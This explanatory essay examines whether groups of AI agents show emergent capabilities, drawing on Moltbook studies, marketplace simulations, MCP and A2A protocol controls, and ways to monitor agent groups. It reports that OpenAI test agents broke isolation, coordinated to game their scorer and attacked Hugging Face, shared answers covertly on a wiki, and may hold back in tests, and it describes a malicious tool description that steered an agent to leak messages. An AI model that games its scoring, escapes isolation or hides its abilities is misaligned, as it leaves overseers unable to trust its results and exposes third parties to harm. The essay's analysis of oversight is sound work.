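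There are good reasons to distrust the percentages. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest long-lived accounts had irregular timing, but they attributed it to scripts running in bursts rather than to human influence. These accounts typically acted again within four minutes, and one had a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The switch from four-hour to half-hour check-ins also happened during the two weeks covered by Li's data. An agent that posted at every check, for eight days at the old rate and five at the new one, would score 1.2, and Li's test would class it as human-influenced even though it followed its schedule exactly. Real agents skip many checks, so the error for a typical account is unknown. Weidener and colleagues also cite a separate study that found no reliable four-hour rhythm on the site.

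Li's main evidence for the method comes from a 44-hour shutdown at the start of February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 88% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. Li takes this to mean that accounts run by people came back first. But this contradicts Li's explanation for a surge of accounts with regular timing in the days after the restart, which is that they needed no manual reconnection and resumed before the human operators did.

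The evidence that doesn't depend on this test is more persuasive. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's first sample, nearly all on one day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a single operator with a script. The phrase "my human", which many readers found touching or sinister, appeared in the site's own suggestions for what to post. Even an agent that posts without prompting does so in a character that its owner can write into a settings file.

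Nobody knows what fraction of the activity on Moltbook was spontaneous, and there is no good evidence that any of the famous posts were. Even if agents did spontaneously start a religion, it would be at most an emergent behaviour rather than an emergent capability, since a single agent can easily write scripture.

### Did the agents police each other?

Agents on Moltbook often gave each other instructions, which could be dangerous if other agents carried them out. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for words such as "run", "use", "should" and "steps", and found at least one in 18.4% of them. They then searched the replies for words such as "unsafe" and "risky". Warnings were more common in replies to instructions than in replies to other posts, which Manik and Wang interpreted as early norm enforcement without human oversight.

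The method can't support a claim that strong. A post such as "you should read this poem" counts as an instruction, and a reply such as "this isn't risky at all" could count as a warning. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they have no evidence about whether any agent carried out an instruction. The warnings also have a simpler explanation. Developers train models to caution people about unsafe commands, so the pattern may well be just the sum of what each agent would do alone.

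A flood of token spam is a better test. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked about 148,000 agents during the site's first month, when 57% of all posts were for a home-made cryptocurrency called mbc-20. There were 356,389 such posts on 9 February alone. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, of which 305 were complaints. Some came from communities that the spam had not reached, which *MoltNet* describes as enforcement across community boundaries.

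That is about one complaint for every 2,000 spam posts. The agents could also downvote, a more effective sanction, but they rarely did. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. On posts, downvotes came to 0.6% of the number of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10–20% of all votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no sign of agents enforcing norms. The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because some agents objected in words but with no visible effect on the spam. This is weak evidence of emergent norm enforcement, which a marketplace operator would be unwise to count on.

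There is more evidence of copying, although it is hard to measure. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, identified 10,323 cascades, which they define as sets of posts by different agents that share a phrase. Most are small. Their sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so cascades at least ten times as large are about 37 times as rare. Some of these cascades probably don't involve copying, because a shared phrase could be as short as two words, and agents built on the same model will often produce the same phrase without having read each other's posts.

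### Did they solve anything together?

Yee and Koh also ran the closest thing to a test for emergent capability on Moltbook. Of 60,045 technical discussions, they selected the 164 that had at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of activity. They scored each out of 1, based on whether it contained code, whether the code was valid, whether it came with tests and how substantial the comments were. Only 11 (6.7%) reached 0.5. On average, the 164 discussions scored 0.88 standard deviations below similar threads in which a single agent worked alone.

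Yee and Koh warn that the joint discussions may have dealt with harder problems. Another flaw is that a thread without code can score at most 0.3, so a group that solved a problem in plain words would count as a failure. The search through 60,000 discussions found no sign of agents doing together what they couldn't do alone, though this doesn't prove that they got in each other's way.

Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, written after Meta bought the site. They describe a constructive community driven by collaborative problem solving. Their evidence for this is largely the tone of 3,050 posts and the comments on them, but agents can be polite to each other without solving any problems.

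The structure of the conversations makes joint work unlikely. In 86% of the threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, no comment received a reply. In 91%, the agent that started the thread never commented in it. When one agent commented on another's posts, the second agent commented on the first agent's posts in about 3% of cases, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. If the oak purchase had followed this pattern, agent A would have posted a request for prices, received a compliment within a minute and never returned to read it.

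### Conventions in a laboratory game

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of people posing as agents. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* summarises one by Ashery and colleagues (2025), who had small populations of language model agents play the "naming game". Each round pairs two agents at random. Each agent picks a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice, and both are rewarded if the words match and penalised if they don't. Although each agent plays with only one partner at a time, the whole population ends up using the same word.

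Agents rewarded for choosing the same word can be expected to do so eventually. More surprisingly, Ashery and colleagues found that a population can settle on a word that its members would be unlikely to choose individually, which they call collective bias.

A model much cruder than the experiment shows how this could happen. Suppose there are two words, P and Q, and only 20% of agents start with P. After a mismatch, a P user switches to Q with probability 0.3, while a Q user switches to P with probability 0.5. If x is the share of agents using P, the chance that an agent uses P and meets a Q user is x(1 − x), and the chance of the reverse is the same. In each round, then, x changes on average by

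x(1 − x)(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2x(1 − x).

This is positive as long as both words are in use, so P keeps gaining. P's share of the population passes 50% in the eighth round and 95% in the twenty-second. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would have seen Q four times out of five and wrongly predicted that Q would win.

This is a clear case of emergent behaviour with no new capability, because every agent could say either word from the start. In a marketplace, the same process could settle financial questions, such as what a "delivered" price includes or how large a discount to open with. But the game is very simple, and real agents would have many other reasons to prefer one term to another.

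### A simulated market

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is much closer to the oak purchase. It simulates a market where some agents act for customers and others for businesses, and it covers the whole deal, from search and enquiry through any negotiation to payment. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so the experimenters can calculate how much better off a deal leaves everyone. They can also test how easily one side manipulates the other and whether the agents' choices are biased. The software is open source, so other researchers can repeat the experiments with newer models or different market rules.

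A simulation like this can reveal emergent behaviour, such as a bias that rewards the wrong sellers across a whole market, but it is less suited to finding emergent capability. Every sale trivially requires both a buyer and a seller, so counting sales would not reveal any capability of interest. One experimenter also controls every agent in the simulation, unlike in an open marketplace.

### The attack on Hugging Face

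In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of their hacking skills, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research.

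Agents that had been failing separately began to work together through the shared medium. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The first message on the main board appeared on 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July there were more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent began organising the others and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. The agents also developed conventions for claiming work and for telling each other to stop. Nobody had assigned these roles or written these rules, so the behaviour was emergent, and it was much more practical than anything on Moltbook.

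The incident is also the best evidence so far of an emergent capability outside a planned team. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked their own scores on experiments to learn something for the group. That conclusion concerns the projects to deceive the test's automatic scorer, from which the attack grew, so it doesn't establish that a single agent could not have broken into Hugging Face. No one gave a single agent the same total time and computing power for comparison. There were also over a thousand very long transcripts, so METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says were often unreliable.

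The group was capable but badly mistaken. Its members believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers, and they put enormous effort into defeating this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the agents to people in a disaster who lose their usual means of communication and improvise another. He argues that how well such a group coordinates, whether its beliefs are true and whether it stays within its authority are separate questions. A monitor would have missed the group's error if it looked only for competent, purposeful work, and might have missed the attack if it looked for confusion.

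The two cases differ in too many ways to show why the July agents cooperated and Moltbook's chattered. The July agents had a common goal, which Moltbook's lacked, but they were also newer, came from one developer and included a model that OpenAI itself describes as highly persistent.

The attack began on 11 July, and its target, Hugging Face, raised the alarm. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that it had detected an intrusion "earlier this week" and that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day, still unaware that the agents were its own. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI identified the attack on its internal service on 19 July. It made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, when it contacted the company about stolen credentials and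 learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. That was nine days after the attack began and twelve after the first message on the board, although OpenAI ran all the agents and owned the service they used to communicate.

An earlier case took longer to discover. Simon recounts that from May 2026, OpenAI agents working on web research tasks made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German wiki for programmers, where they shared answers and techniques under more than 3,700 self-chosen names. Reuters reports that outside researchers discovered this in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. An agent that copies an answer from the wiki can complete a task it might have failed alone, but nobody has measured how often that happened. In one respect, the wiki was closer to an open marketplace than the July attack was, because it was on the public internet,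 where other companies' agents could have joined in.

In both cases, though, every known participant belonged to OpenAI. These cases show that agents can organise themselves without being instructed to, but not that agents with different principals would. In the July investigation, METR could reconstruct what happened because one company held the transcripts and agreed to share about 1,300 of them. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 1,200 operators, each operator would have had only the record of one agent exchanging messages with strangers for a few days.

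## What can the protocols record, limit or stop?

MCP and A2A let an operator log its own agent's traffic, slow callers down, refuse those it doesn't recognise, and ask for a task to stop. Neither standard provides a complete record of a job that runs across several operators, or a way to stop the whole job.

In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation that a programmer can set aside for a good reason, and "may" marks an option. Most of what a monitor would want comes under "should" or "may". For example, MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but software that never asks for approval can still comply.

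| | MCP (July 2026 version) | A2A (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Caller should give a name, which the protocol does not verify | Operator may name itself on its Agent Card and may sign the card |
| Permission | Optional; where servers use it, each token must work for one server only | Server must check the caller's permission on every operation |
| Records | Caller should log tool calls and may add a trace identifier | Each task has an identifier, a state and a history |
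| Stopping | Server should stop cancelled work, but for long tasks it need only acknowledge the request | Caller can ask to cancel, but the agent may not support it |
| Limits | Server must limit the rate of calls, at a level it chooses | No operation for setting a budget |

### Who is calling, and with whose permission?

Every MCP request must state which version of the standard it follows and what the calling software can handle, but the caller's name is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that these names are self-reported, meant for display and debugging, and should not be used for security decisions. Agent A could call itself "C" and its requests would still be valid.

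An A2A Agent Card must give the agent's name, description, version, address and skills. The signature and the field for the organisation that provides the agent are optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. To sign a card, the operator standardises the order and spacing of its contents and signs the result with a private key. A's software can then check the signature against the operator's public key, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide. The check fails if somebody has altered the card. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key published the card, but not that C is honest or good at extracting prices.

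A server can learn more about a caller from its permissions than from its name. MCP's optional permission system uses OAuth, the standard behind the buttons that let one website use your account on another. If the furniture company's stock server uses this system, it refuses A's first request and specifies which permission, or "scope", A needs, such as reading files. A person approves the permission on a web page, and A's software receives a token, a string of characters that it attaches to every later request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the server to reject any token issued for a different server.

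If A later tries to change files as well as read them, the server refuses again and names the missing scope. A's software should then request a new token that covers the scopes it requested earlier plus the new one. A's authority can therefore grow over a long job in steps that each look small.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids servers to pass on the tokens they receive. If the stock server has to query another company's database to answer A, it therefore needs a separate token. This rule stops a stolen token from working on several services, but it also means that the second company may see only the stock server, and not A or the person who approved the request.

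A2A is stricter about checking permissions. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that a server must check the caller's permission on every operation, including requests to list or cancel tasks, before it reveals whether a task exists. A card can also list the permissions each skill needs. But the 2025 version of the A2A Protocol left operators to arrange how callers get their credentials.

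Many operators do less than the standards recommend. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a May review by the US National Security Agency, reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely. The review covered the previous version of MCP, but authorization is still optional in the July version. MCP also relies on "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If agent A's operator gives A's token to agent B's operator, the server's log will show A making B's calls. The OpenAI keys that agents on Moltbook put in their private messages also work for whoever holds them.

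### Following the oak purchase through the logs

Assume that every operator in the oak purchase logs each message it sends or receives in full, and that nobody adds a trace identifier. The job runs as follows:

1. A asks the company's stock server, through MCP, how much oak the workshop uses.
2. A sends B an A2A task to find the price lists of forty sawmills.
3. B calls a search tool forty times through MCP and returns the price lists to A.
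4. A sends the lists to C in a second A2A task and asks for a table.
5. C sends twenty of the lists to a fifth agent, E, and returns the finished table to A.
6. A sends D the table and asks for a ranking by delivered price.
7. D runs its program on a rented server that it reaches through MCP, and returns the ranking.
8. A sends the order and the payment mandates to the winning sawmill.

| Operator of | What its log contains | What its log leaves out |
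|---|---|---|
| A | Exchanges with the stock server, B, C, D and the sawmill | B's searches, D's program, the existence of E |
| B | A's request, the forty searches, the price lists | What A did with the lists |
| C | The price lists, the handover to E, the finished table | Who found the lists, what the table was for |
| D | The table, the program, the ranking | Who made the table, whether anybody ordered anything |
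| E | Twenty price lists and C's instructions | The existence of A and the furniture company |
| The search tool | Forty searches under B's token | Who wanted the results, and why |

Both ends of each of the job's eight connections log it, so no log has a gap. But A's operator can see only five of the connections, the operators of B, C and D can see two each, and every other operator can see one.

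A's operator sees as much as it does because A is the hub. If A had handed the whole job to B, which passed the rest to C, which passed the rest to D, each operator would have seen only its immediate neighbours, however long the chain. A2A's identifiers don't fix this. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide lists a task's contents as a task ID, a context ID, a state, a history and artifacts, but C's task for A and E's task for C are separate tasks with separate histories.

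MCP's July 2026 version made local logs slightly harder to interpret by removing sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Previously, a server could issue a session identifier, which the caller repeated in every request. A server that requires tokens can still group calls by token. If it doesn't require them, B's forty searches may look much like one search by each of forty agents, unless the operator groups calls by internet address.

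The same version began to phase out MCP's own logging feature, which carried a server's diagnostic messages to its caller but never provided an audit trail, a record for reconstructing what happened and who did it. MCP still recommends that callers log tool use for audit, but the NSA found that many operators keep no logs or record only minimal data. The agency recommends logging every call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a digital fingerprint of the result.

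Even excellent logs of MCP and A2A traffic would miss communication between agents through other channels. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a shared internal service in July 2026, and through the pages of a German wiki before that. If one agent edits a web page and another reads it, neither protocol records a message between them.

### What would join the logs together?

The simplest fix is to give the whole job one identifier. MCP now specifies an optional field for it, "traceparent", which holds a 32-character identifier for the job and a 16-character identifier for the step that made the call. A's software would create the job identifier, and each agent would copy it into every message it sent, replacing the step identifier with its own. A2A requests sent over the web can carry the same field in their headers.

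Anyone who later gathered the logs could find every entry with the long identifier and use the short identifiers to work out that A called C and C called E. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026) describes a trace that follows a tool call through a server to whatever that server calls next, and appears as a single tree in one monitoring system. Nobody runs such a system for the oak purchase, as somebody would within one company.

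The identifier is also easy to lose. If each operator independently passes it on 90% of the time, it survives five handovers only 59% of the time. An operator that wants to hide E can leave the field out or make up a new number, because nothing in the field proves where the number came from. A shared number also does not give anyone the right to read another company's logs. Even with perfect identifiers, somebody would have to pool the logs and know what to look for in them.

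A trace can show that C called E, but not that anyone allowed C to do so. A signed delegation record would show that permission. A would sign a statement that C may extract prices from these forty files for the furniture company until 5 p.m. and may pass work on once. C would then sign a second statement, with A's attached, that gives E access to twenty of the files until 4 p.m. and forbids further handovers. E's software could check both signatures and confirm that C had granted only permissions it held. C's operator could not plausibly deny the handover later.

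Checking each record separately isn't always enough. Suppose agent A may spend £2,000 and grants £1,500 to B for database access and £1,500 to D for computing time. Each grant is below £2,000, so it looks valid to the agent that receives it, but together they exceed A's authority by £1,000. Somebody has to keep a running total, which the recipients can't do because neither knows about the other.

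Neither MCP nor A2A requires such records. Token Exchange, an extension of OAuth, has a field for naming a party that acts on behalf of another, but it is not one of the standards behind MCP's permission system. The NSA suggests adding signatures and expiry times to MCP messages so that recipients can detect altered, delayed or copied messages. This would be a useful start, but a signature identifies only the sender, not who authorised the sender.

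### What happens when somebody cancels?

Suppose the furniture company realises that it asked for the wrong timber and tells A to stop everything while C and E are still working.

A's software cancels an ordinary MCP request over the web by closing the connection on which it is waiting for an answer. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) requires the server to treat the closure as a cancellation and recommends that it stop work, but lets it continue if it can't cancel that kind of request. The rules are weaker for jobs that take too long to wait for. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an optional extension, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel but "is not obligated to actually stop the work", so the task may still run to completion.

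The July 2026 version also removed the command for listing tasks, because a server without sessions can't safely determine which caller should see which tasks. A caller needs a task's identifier to cancel it, so an agent that crashes and loses its identifiers can no longer stop the work it started. The extension recommends saving identifiers in durable storage so that the caller can resume checking on its tasks after a crash.

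A2A still has a command for listing tasks and also has one for cancelling them, although Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says updates on a cancelled task will end only "if supported". The larger problem is that A can't normally cancel E's task. A doesn't have the task's identifier, and even if it did, E's server should refuse the request because A is an outsider to that task. The permission check that stops outsiders from cancelling tasks also means that only C can normally cancel E's. If C marks its own task as cancelled and never contacts E, A's operator will see "cancelled" while E keeps working.

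C's operator could switch C off, but that would interrupt service to C's other customers and leave E running. Cancelling also can't undo finished steps. Once a sawmill has accepted the order, the furniture company has to ask to be released from it. Stopping a large group of agents would require many operators to act together, and neither protocol provides a way to coordinate them.

### Limits on calls and spending

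Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls but doesn't specify a rate. Each server counts only the calls it receives. If forty sawmills each run a server that accepts 60 calls a minute, B can make 2,400 calls a minute without exceeding any server's limit.

Control is easier for a company that sends all its agents' traffic through a gateway, a checkpoint on its own network. Since July 2026, MCP requests over the web must include the request type and tool name in their headers, which a gateway can read without opening the message. The gateway can therefore count calls by tool, as the Model Context Protocol release notes point out. A server can also have callers copy a chosen parameter into a header. If a payment tool did this with the amount in whole pence, the furniture company's gateway could block anything above 200,000 (£2,000). Servers reject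 requests whose headers and contents disagree, which should prevent an agent from showing the gateway a smaller figure than it sends to the tool.

This gateway covers one company's traffic through one protocol. MCP has no general spending cap, and A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists operations for tasks such as sending messages and cancelling work, but none for setting budgets. In the oak purchase, the cap comes from the payment mandate, which limits A to £2,000. The mandate works well to protect the furniture company from an agent that overspends, but it does much less to limit a group. C's operator can pay E with its own money, and a hundred buyers with £2,000 mandates can order £200,000 of oak between them without exceeding any one mandate.

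### Controls from outside the protocols

Reid and colleagues observe that as agents move from one company's systems into open environments, the controls on them shift from that company to shared frameworks and public infrastructure. Only some of that infrastructure exists, and the rest is planned.

| Control | What it can do | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from a registry | Hide a tool or skill from new users | In use |
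| Signed software releases | Show who released a tool and that nobody has altered it | In use, usually optional |
| Web Bot Auth | Show whose key signed a web request | Draft standard, already in use at some large companies |
| Verifiable credentials | Let an issuer vouch for facts about an agent or its owner | Finished standard, but new to agents |
| Binding to a legal person | Let authorities trace an agent to somebody responsible | Built in China, with launch planned for July to September |
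| Payment mandates | Cap what an agent can spend for its principal | Published, with further development under way |
| Withdrawal of credentials | Cut off an agent's access | In use for individual services, with no common system |
| Signed delegation records | Show who gave authority to whom | Mostly proposals |

Removing a malicious tool from a registry stops new users from finding it there. It doesn't delete installed copies, shut down the tool's server or remove the tool from other registries. An agent that has already saved the server's address can keep calling the server.

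Signing helps detect tampering with software that users install. Package registries such as npm and PyPI let publishers attach a signed record that ties a release to its source, and checking the file against that record will fail if an attacker later replaces the file. Signing doesn't protect against a malicious publisher, and it provides little assurance about a remote server, whose operator can change the code at any time.

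The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that could also read WhatsApp messages. The server's tool description was harmless at installation, and a signature on it would have been genuine. After the second use, the description changed and steered the agent into exposing the messages. The agent's software could catch such a change by storing a fingerprint of the description the user approved and asking for approval again if it changed. The malicious server had no access to WhatsApp of its own, so the attack worked only because somebody had connected it to an agent that did.

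Web Bot Auth and verifiable credentials can help identify an agent's operator. Under Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes a public key on its own web domain, and its agent signs every web request with the matching private key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can check the signatures. A signature connects a request to a domain but doesn't show who owns the domain. To show that its operator is a real company, B could present a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement from an issuer such as a company register.

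Identity schemes are voluntary. Somebody who runs OpenClaw on a laptop can leave its requests unsigned, and an agent that one sawmill turns away can try another that accepts agents it doesn't know. The schemes will therefore be most effective where agents need something they can't easily get elsewhere, such as a payment network, and least effective on the open web, where the July attack and the wiki edits took place.

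### Taking credentials back

An agent that misbehaves should lose its credentials, but agent A may hold five from five different issuers, one each for the stock server, B, C, D and the sawmill. No single office can cancel them all. MCP also doesn't specify how to revoke a token, according to the NSA.

A credential's signature remains mathematically valid after the issuer withdraws the credential. The sawmill could check A's credential with the issuer on every call, but that would be slow and would let the issuer track where A uses it. It could periodically download a list of withdrawn credentials, if it knew which issuers' lists to download. Or the issuer could issue short-lived credentials, as MCP recommends for tokens.

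If access ends only when a token expires, the delay in cutting off an agent depends on how long the token lasts. If an issuer stops renewing A's one-hour token at a random moment, A can still use it for another 30 minutes on average. An agent that makes ten calls a second would make 18,000 calls in that time. A five-minute token would reduce the average to 1,500 calls, but the issuer would have to issue tokens twelve times as often. Neither token lifetime is much use against an agent that needs only one call to do serious damage.

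A company can control access more easily for its own agents. A new Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension lets an organisation grant access to MCP servers centrally, through the identity system it uses for staff logins. This should let it remove access centrally too, but that doesn't help a business dealing with an agent that belongs to someone else.

### Anonymous until something goes wrong

Identity requirements also reduce privacy for people who have done nothing wrong. If A had to show the furniture company's legal name to every service it used, forty sawmills would learn who was shopping for oak, and any platform in between could build a history of the company's purchases. Individuals and small businesses that run agents have the same concern and less power to negotiate.

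Operators could stay anonymous until there is a legal reason to identify them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes a national system in China that splits the identifying information between two government agencies. The Ministry of Public Security holds each person's verified identity, and the State Information Center records which agents belong to each pseudonym, so neither agency alone can link a person to their agents. When an agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a signed proof that a verified person is behind it. The proof doesn't reveal who that person is, but the service can link all the calls in which the same agent presents one. After an incident, a legal authority can compel both agencies to hand over their records, which can then be matched to identify the operator.

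He and colleagues argue that harm with legal consequences calls for this. Logs can show what an agent did without identifying anyone the victim can sue, and a bad reputation doesn't compensate anyone. They acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the split between the two agencies is organisational rather than mathematical, so a state that can compel both can identify anyone. They reply that compelling both at least leaves records in each. Those records are a safeguard only where someone independent can inspect them and object. The proof may also lead to a straw man, a real person who registered the agent but isn't responsible for it.

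These claims come from the system's builders. Three of the four co-authors work for organisations that operate or developed it, and they wrote before its launch, with no data on how it performs. By their account, withdrawing an agent's credential takes effect the next time the agent calls a service that checks for one. Services that don't require accountability may accept calls without a credential, so an agent can keep using them after losing its credential.

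The State Information Center's half of the records may be the most useful part of the design for monitoring. If 500 agents all recommended the same sawmill, those records could in principle show whether the agents belonged to 500 people or to one, without revealing any names. On Moltbook, nobody could tell whether agents had separate owners until Wiz found an exposed database.

The same check would be hard to run across borders. He and colleagues contrast China's model with the European Union's digital identity wallet, in which users hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal, and predict that agent economies will split according to which legal systems people trust. If A's operator were in Germany and C's in China, each might have a verified identity at home that the other country's authorities couldn't trace or didn't accept.

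## How could anyone detect a capability that no single agent has?

To find an emergent capability, evaluators can test agents together before release or watch groups of agents at work. Testing agents one at a time won't find it, because each agent fails the task alone. Similarly, Reid and colleagues point out that agents that each pass their own safety tests can still fail as a system. Such failures often take many rounds of interaction to develop, so question-and-answer tests usually miss them.

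### The number of possible groups

Nobody can test every group of agents instead. A marketplace of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of larger groups grows much faster. The table below assumes 1,000 agents and a cost of one cent per test.

| Group size | Possible groups | Cost of testing each once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $10 |
| 2 | 499,500 | $4,995 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | $1.7 million |
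| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | $414 million |

Testing each group once is also not enough. If a group succeeds 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. New tests are also needed whenever the marketplace changes. An agent joining a marketplace of 1,000 creates 1,000 new pairs and 499,500 new triples, and when an existing agent is updated, its old results may no longer hold.

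Most of these groups will never form, so a tester could concentrate on agents that complement each other, such as one with a customer login and another with a payment card, or on agents that already work together. Finding complementary agents requires accurate descriptions of what each agent can do, which Agent Cards don't guarantee. Finding agents that already work together requires someone to monitor their interactions.

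### Testing agents together

Reid and colleagues recommend starting joint tests in a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then making the tests more realistic as confidence grows. Testers should also deliberately introduce faults, such as by making one agent unavailable or corrupting its output, to see whether the other agents contain the fault or spread it. Where several organisations share a platform, its rules could require each to enter its agents in a common test and share the results. Several projects are developing environments for joint tests.

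To find emergent capability, a joint test would also have to run each member alone on the same tasks. If the four operators in the oak purchase had all joined one platform, the platform could do this fairly easily. But if A found D through a card on a website, D's operator has no duty to take part. A's operator could build a stand-in for D, and Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible strangers, including copies of the operator's own agent. The results then depend on how well the operator guesses what D is like. For example, A can't write code, so testing it with copies of itself wouldn't show what it could do with D's help.

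Even a realistic test goes out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of rivals. Six months later it may face dozens of agents from many providers, competing for the same few slots with new strategies. A small test may also miss some behaviour entirely. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a chapter on the reliability of agents, points out that some emergent behaviour appears only at large scale. Four of the agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face might have done nothing remarkable in a test environment.

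Agents may also conceal what they can do. A single success proves that a group has a capability, but a failed test doesn't rule it out, because a member may have held back, perhaps because its operator gains from appearing harmless. Reid and colleagues conclude that an operator should test how well its own agent withstands a capable, hostile and unfamiliar agent. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't measure what the unfamiliar agent and its partners can do together.

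### Drawing the interaction graph

Live monitoring avoids some of these problems because it observes the groups that actually form. Tomašev and colleagues propose searching an interaction graph, a map of which agents call, pay or influence which others. They describe the idea in outline, but a working version would need roughly these steps:

1. Collect records of calls, payments and shared files, with the time of each.
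2. Draw each agent as a point and each relationship as a line, thicker where agents exchange more.
3. Look for groups whose members deal with each other far more than with outsiders, and keep doing so.
4. Check whether such a group is gathering money, computing power or tools.
5. Check whether its success at difficult tasks has suddenly improved.

Tomašev and colleagues call a group that passes these checks a possible "intelligence core". The same search could also find groups with narrower abilities.

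The third step relies on density, the share of possible pairs in a group that are connected. If each of 1,000 agents deals with ten others, the market has 5,000 connections out of 499,500 possible ones, a density of 1%. A random set of ten agents would have about 0.45 connections among its 45 pairs, so a set with 40 would stand out. The oak purchase would be harder to find because A deals with B, C and D, but they don't deal with each other, which gives three connections out of six. If the four agents never work together again, there is also no lasting pattern to find.

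Agents are also hard to track over time. Tomašev and colleagues note that operators can delete an agent and restart it, copy it, or have it act through helpers. If D's operator replaces D every night, a long-standing partnership looks like a series of brief contacts with different agents. The graph therefore needs lasting identities, which current protocols don't require.

A more basic difficulty is that harmless and harmful groups can have the same shape. A group that buys oak and a group that smuggles protected timber might both consist of one planner and three helpers. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves a related limit. Two groups with identical unlabelled graphs can differ in whether each piece of work went to the most suitable available agent, or one nearly as suitable. A monitor that sees only the shape can't always detect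 this difference, which matters because a better orchestrator would improve the choice of helpers.

Reading the contents of the messages would help with detection. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, separates monitors that look for explicit signals, such as an odd sequence of actions, from monitors that compare an agent's actions with its task. Only the second kind could flag a request for freight quotes as suspicious, and only if the monitor has information that the timber is illegal to import.

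A monitor with complete records may not need the graph. In *EAIR* (2026), an AI auditor examined 100 recorded runs of agent teams like those companies use, in which the researchers had planted problems. The auditor found the problems whether it had a labelled graph, the graph without labels or no graph. But it could search one organisation's full records. In an open marketplace, a monitor is more likely to have the graph of who called whom than the contents of those calls.

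Some monitors use only the pattern of interactions between agents. *DIG to Heal* (2026) describes an AI judge that watches a cooperating team without seeing its tasks or reasoning. It warns when agents keep passing along work that nobody uses, when several agents solve the same part of a problem, or when one agent combines material from separate lines of work. These are useful signs of trouble inside one team. In a marketplace, though, A matches the third sign whenever it combines the workshop's oak consumption with the sawmills' prices, so the judge would flag ordinary composition.

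### Indicators of a sudden change

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest tracking several quantities over time, including how often agents transact, how fast they create new tools or new agents, how much computing power one group controls, and how often agents succeed at benchmark tasks.

Transaction rates are easy to measure but are weak evidence of capability. The July attackers' message board collected messages and files for five days, and cryptocurrency spam on Moltbook produced about five times that number of posts in a single day. A monitor that ranked groups by volume would have placed the spam above the attackers.

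New tools pose a similar problem because their number is growing quickly anyway. Stein's count of MCP tools grew by roughly 32% a month from January 2025. An alarm set at twice the January total would have gone off by April even if nothing unusual had happened. A monitor would have to look for departures from the trend, or for one group that creates tools much faster than the rest of the market.

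Task success comes closest to measuring emergent capability, but somebody has to check that the task succeeded. A2A's "completed" state is only the remote agent's own report. A marketplace could get better evidence by posting test jobs with known answers that no listed agent can do reliably alone. In the earlier example, a better orchestrator raised the team's success rate from 8% to 56%. On 20 test jobs a week, that would mean about 11 successes instead of fewer than two. An alarm set at six successes would sound by chance in fewer than one week in a hundred, and would miss the jump in fewer than one week in a hundred. However, this method detects only the abilities that the test jobs require. It would not directly test whether agents can break into a company, because no responsible marketplace would post that job.

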